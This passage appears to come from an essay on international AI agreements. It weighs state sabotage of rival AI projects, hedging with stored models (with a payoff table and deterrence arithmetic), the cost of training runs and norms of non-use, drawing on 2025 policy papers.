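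The harshest response short of war is sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which each power could disable a rival's threatening AI project. A state would start with spying and covert interference, such as making chips fail more often, and could move on to open cyberattacks and then physical attacks. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that rivals make these steps clear to one another in advance and improve their cyberweapons so that they don't need to attack physically.

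Sabotage works much better for enforcing a limit on training than a limit on use. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that large pretraining runs might be relatively easy to disrupt because they depend on many machines working together. To stop the use of a finished model, a saboteur would have to disable every data centre that might run a copy, including those that serve hospitals and banks. Also, if the agreement permits training, a state that sabotages a training run is attacking a lawful activity.

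The threat of sabotage also depends on conditions that may not last. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that AI projects would have to be secure enough to keep criminals from getting the models but open enough for rival states to monitor and disrupt the projects. It also expresses doubt that leaders would carry out aggressive sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that better monitoring could make covert sabotage infeasible, leaving only attacks that risk military escalation. Nobody knows how dangerous such attacks would be. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) observes that states have not made their red lines on AI clear, and that it may become impossible to say with confidence who carried out an attack. In that case, both the saboteur and the state that broke the agreement might escape blame.

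### Balanced hedges, lost revenue and norms

Supporters can accept that states will hedge by keeping models in storage, and argue that the hedges would cancel out. If the agreement collapsed, a state's position would depend on which states had a stored model.

| | Rival has no stored model | Rival has an equal one |
|---|---|---|
| State has no stored model | 0 | −100 |
| State has a stored model | 100 | 0 |

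If the agreement collapses, having a model improves a state's position by 100, whatever its rival does. With a 10 per cent chance of collapse, the model is worth 10, so both states pay 5 to train one and neither ends up ahead. But a rival with a model can quickly deploy it in reply to cheating, which makes cheating less attractive while the agreement lasts. If this cuts $G$ from 100 to 20 and $L$ stays at 100, a 17 per cent chance of being caught is enough to deter use, instead of 50 per cent.

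*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests judging agreements by how much the first state to defect would improve its chance of winning the race. By that test, a deployment agreement between states with equally good stored models does well, and a complete pause can do worse. In Gan's game, if two paused countries are exactly equal, one that secretly advances takes the lead at once, and no affordable monitoring deters this unless the cheater needs a long lead to profit. The other country has to restart development before it can respond, while a state with a stored model only has to load it.

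This reply is good if the main fear is that one power will dominate the other, and if each side knows roughly what models the other has. States could learn this by showing each other test results for their stored models. Otherwise each would have to guess, and a cautious government would keep training better models. The reply offers little to countries without a strong model, and nothing to people who fear losing control of AI, because there would be two dangerous models instead of one.

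Another reply is that stored models earn no money, so a ban on deployment would slow development without prohibiting it. In the hedge inequality, the lost sales raise $c$. This should restrain private laboratories and smaller states, but probably not a great power that wanted a hedge. The training run of $10^{27}$ FLOP described earlier would occupy 290,000 H100s for 100 days. At two dollars per chip-hour, a common rental price in 2025, it would cost about $1.4 billion. Research, staff and failed attempts might multiply the figure by ten, to about the price of an American aircraft carrier, which the government also buys without expecting revenue.

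Finally, supporters can argue that states sometimes refrain from using a weapon because using it has become unthinkable. Iklé himself came to trust this more than threats. Arms Control Wonk's *Fred Iklé on the Second Nuclear Age* quotes a later essay in which he compared nuclear deterrence with the record of non-use since 1945 and called the latter "the sturdier of the two". He wrote that the success of deterrence was an interpretation of history, whereas non-use was a fact. During those years of non-use, states built tens of thousands of warheads, much as armies had kept stocks of gas under the Geneva Protocol.

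The norm against using nuclear weapons did not need inspectors, because a nuclear explosion is impossible to miss and everyone agrees on what counts as one. A similar norm might work for some uses of AI. If an army used a swarm of drones to kill without human control, or a government let software launch its missiles, other countries would probably learn of it, although they might argue about how much control people had kept. A norm against using AI for cyberattacks would be weaker, since states already hack one another constantly and often deny it. A norm against using a stored model for AI research would be weaker still, because the work would look like ordinary research even to many of the people doing it. A laboratory could break that norm for a year without outsiders seeing any reason to object.
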